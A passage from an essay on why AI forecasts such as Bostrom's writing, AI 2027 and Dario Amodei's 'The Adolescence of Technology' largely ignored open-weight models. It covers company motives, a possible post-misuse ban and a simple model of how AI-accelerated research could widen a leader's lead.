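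Nobody can list every motive a company might have, and a list wouldn't have shown which companies would release weights. Baidu, for example, published PaddlePaddle in 2016 and had every motive in the table to publish its language models too. A forecaster in 2022 might have picked it as the Chinese company most likely to release weights. Instead, Baidu defended closed models until February 2025, while a hedge fund's laboratory that didn't yet exist in 2022 became China's most important publisher of weights. A careful forecaster could have predicted that some follower would publish without knowing which one.

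Still, the motives that mattered weren't obscure. Bostrom had written down several of them, Spolsky had explained the economics in 2002, and OpenAI was using openness to recruit. An author who wanted to predict company behaviour could have started there. The defence is stronger for writers who had other aims, and strongest for those writing from 2008 to 2014, before anyone had trained a large language model.

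The earlier writers may also turn out to be right if followers stop publishing weights. Alexander thinks open weights probably won't last. He believes the public resists paying to prevent a disaster and then overreacts after one, so governments will leave open models alone until criminals do something alarming with them. He expects this to happen while the damage is still limited, because AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times more effective. He thinks an anthrax attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to bring a ban.

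He acknowledges the main weakness in this argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI helps only a little. He thinks hacking would probably alarm people enough anyway. A ban would also come too late for the models already published. Even if followers stop in 2028, their releases will have shaped competition, prices and access to AI for at least five years.

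### Newer forecasts

Critics say the older omission persisted into 2025, which would suggest that ignorance about weights or about Meta's motives was not its only cause. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes a race towards superintelligence between a leading American company, called OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival. One critic found that it mentions open source only once, in an aside about activists. The critic pointed out that by February 2028 a system in the scenario can plan the release of an organism that would destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, anyone could download a system with that ability by February 2029, yet the scenario continues to 2030 without discussing this.

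Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues had thought about open models "a little bit" and that he wasn't confident in his answer. He believed that open models would be too weak before 2028 to design a dangerous virus on their own, and that few groups wanted to build one. He said he would worry much more if shown, for example, ten groups that wanted to do it and lacked only the knowledge. He wrote that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion "is so long that it means irrelevance", and he expected that by 2028 the leading governments and companies would have enough superintelligent AIs at work to find a terrorist group using an older model or limit the harm it did.

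That answer depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose an open-weight developer is four months behind when the leader's research suddenly becomes ten times faster, and the follower's doesn't speed up at all. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the gap after t months is

4 + 9t,

which reaches 40 months after only four months. If the follower's research also becomes ten times faster, the gap in calendar time shrinks instead, because the follower can retrace four months of old progress in about 12 days. Kokotajlo's conclusion needs the leader to speed up much more than its followers, and a follower with a good model of its own might not fall so far behind.

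Kokotajlo's reply is valuable because it explains an omission, which is rare. He left open models out because he had limited space and thought they wouldn't affect the outcome, not because he had forgotten them. Bostrom's argument for a decisive lead relied on a similar assumption about speed, but he didn't apply it to released models. The critic's best response was that Kokotajlo's answer introduces a worldwide system for monitoring people who use open models, which the scenario doesn't describe. The critic argued that no country could set that up alone within a few years, and that the danger from biological weapons might arrive before the superintelligences that are supposed to prevent it. Kokotajlo also conceded that the leaders in one version of his scenario would realistically attack threatening rivals first, which the published text leaves out.

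In February 2026 the same critic made a similar complaint about "The Adolescence of Technology", a nearly 20,000-word essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on the dangers of powerful AI and how to address them. According to the critic, the essay never mentions open models. Several of the defences Amodei proposed, such as separate programs that block answers about biological weapons, work only on a company's own service.

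The criticism is strongest against Amodei's discussion of individual misuse. It is weaker against his proposal to restrict exports of advanced chips, which would also slow the Chinese companies that publish weights. Amodei doesn't appear to have answered the critic, so we can only guess at his reasons. He may have been writing mainly about what Anthropic could do, or he may have expected closed models to be far enough ahead when it mattered, a view the critic had heard from other researchers. Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models may also have played a part. Amodei had considered open weights by that summer, when he opposed a ban on them but called for compulsory safety tests.

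Silence about open models can also be deliberate. Alexander wrote in August 2026 that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral in the dispute over them, and that he knew of none that made opposing them a central cause. He recommended neutrality too, arguing that the companies that support open weights are numerous and determined, and that a campaign against them would use up influence that safety advocates need for dangers that give no warning. He also thinks closed models will stay about six months ahead, so if their developers learn to control them, those models could help people prepare before equally capable open ones arrive.
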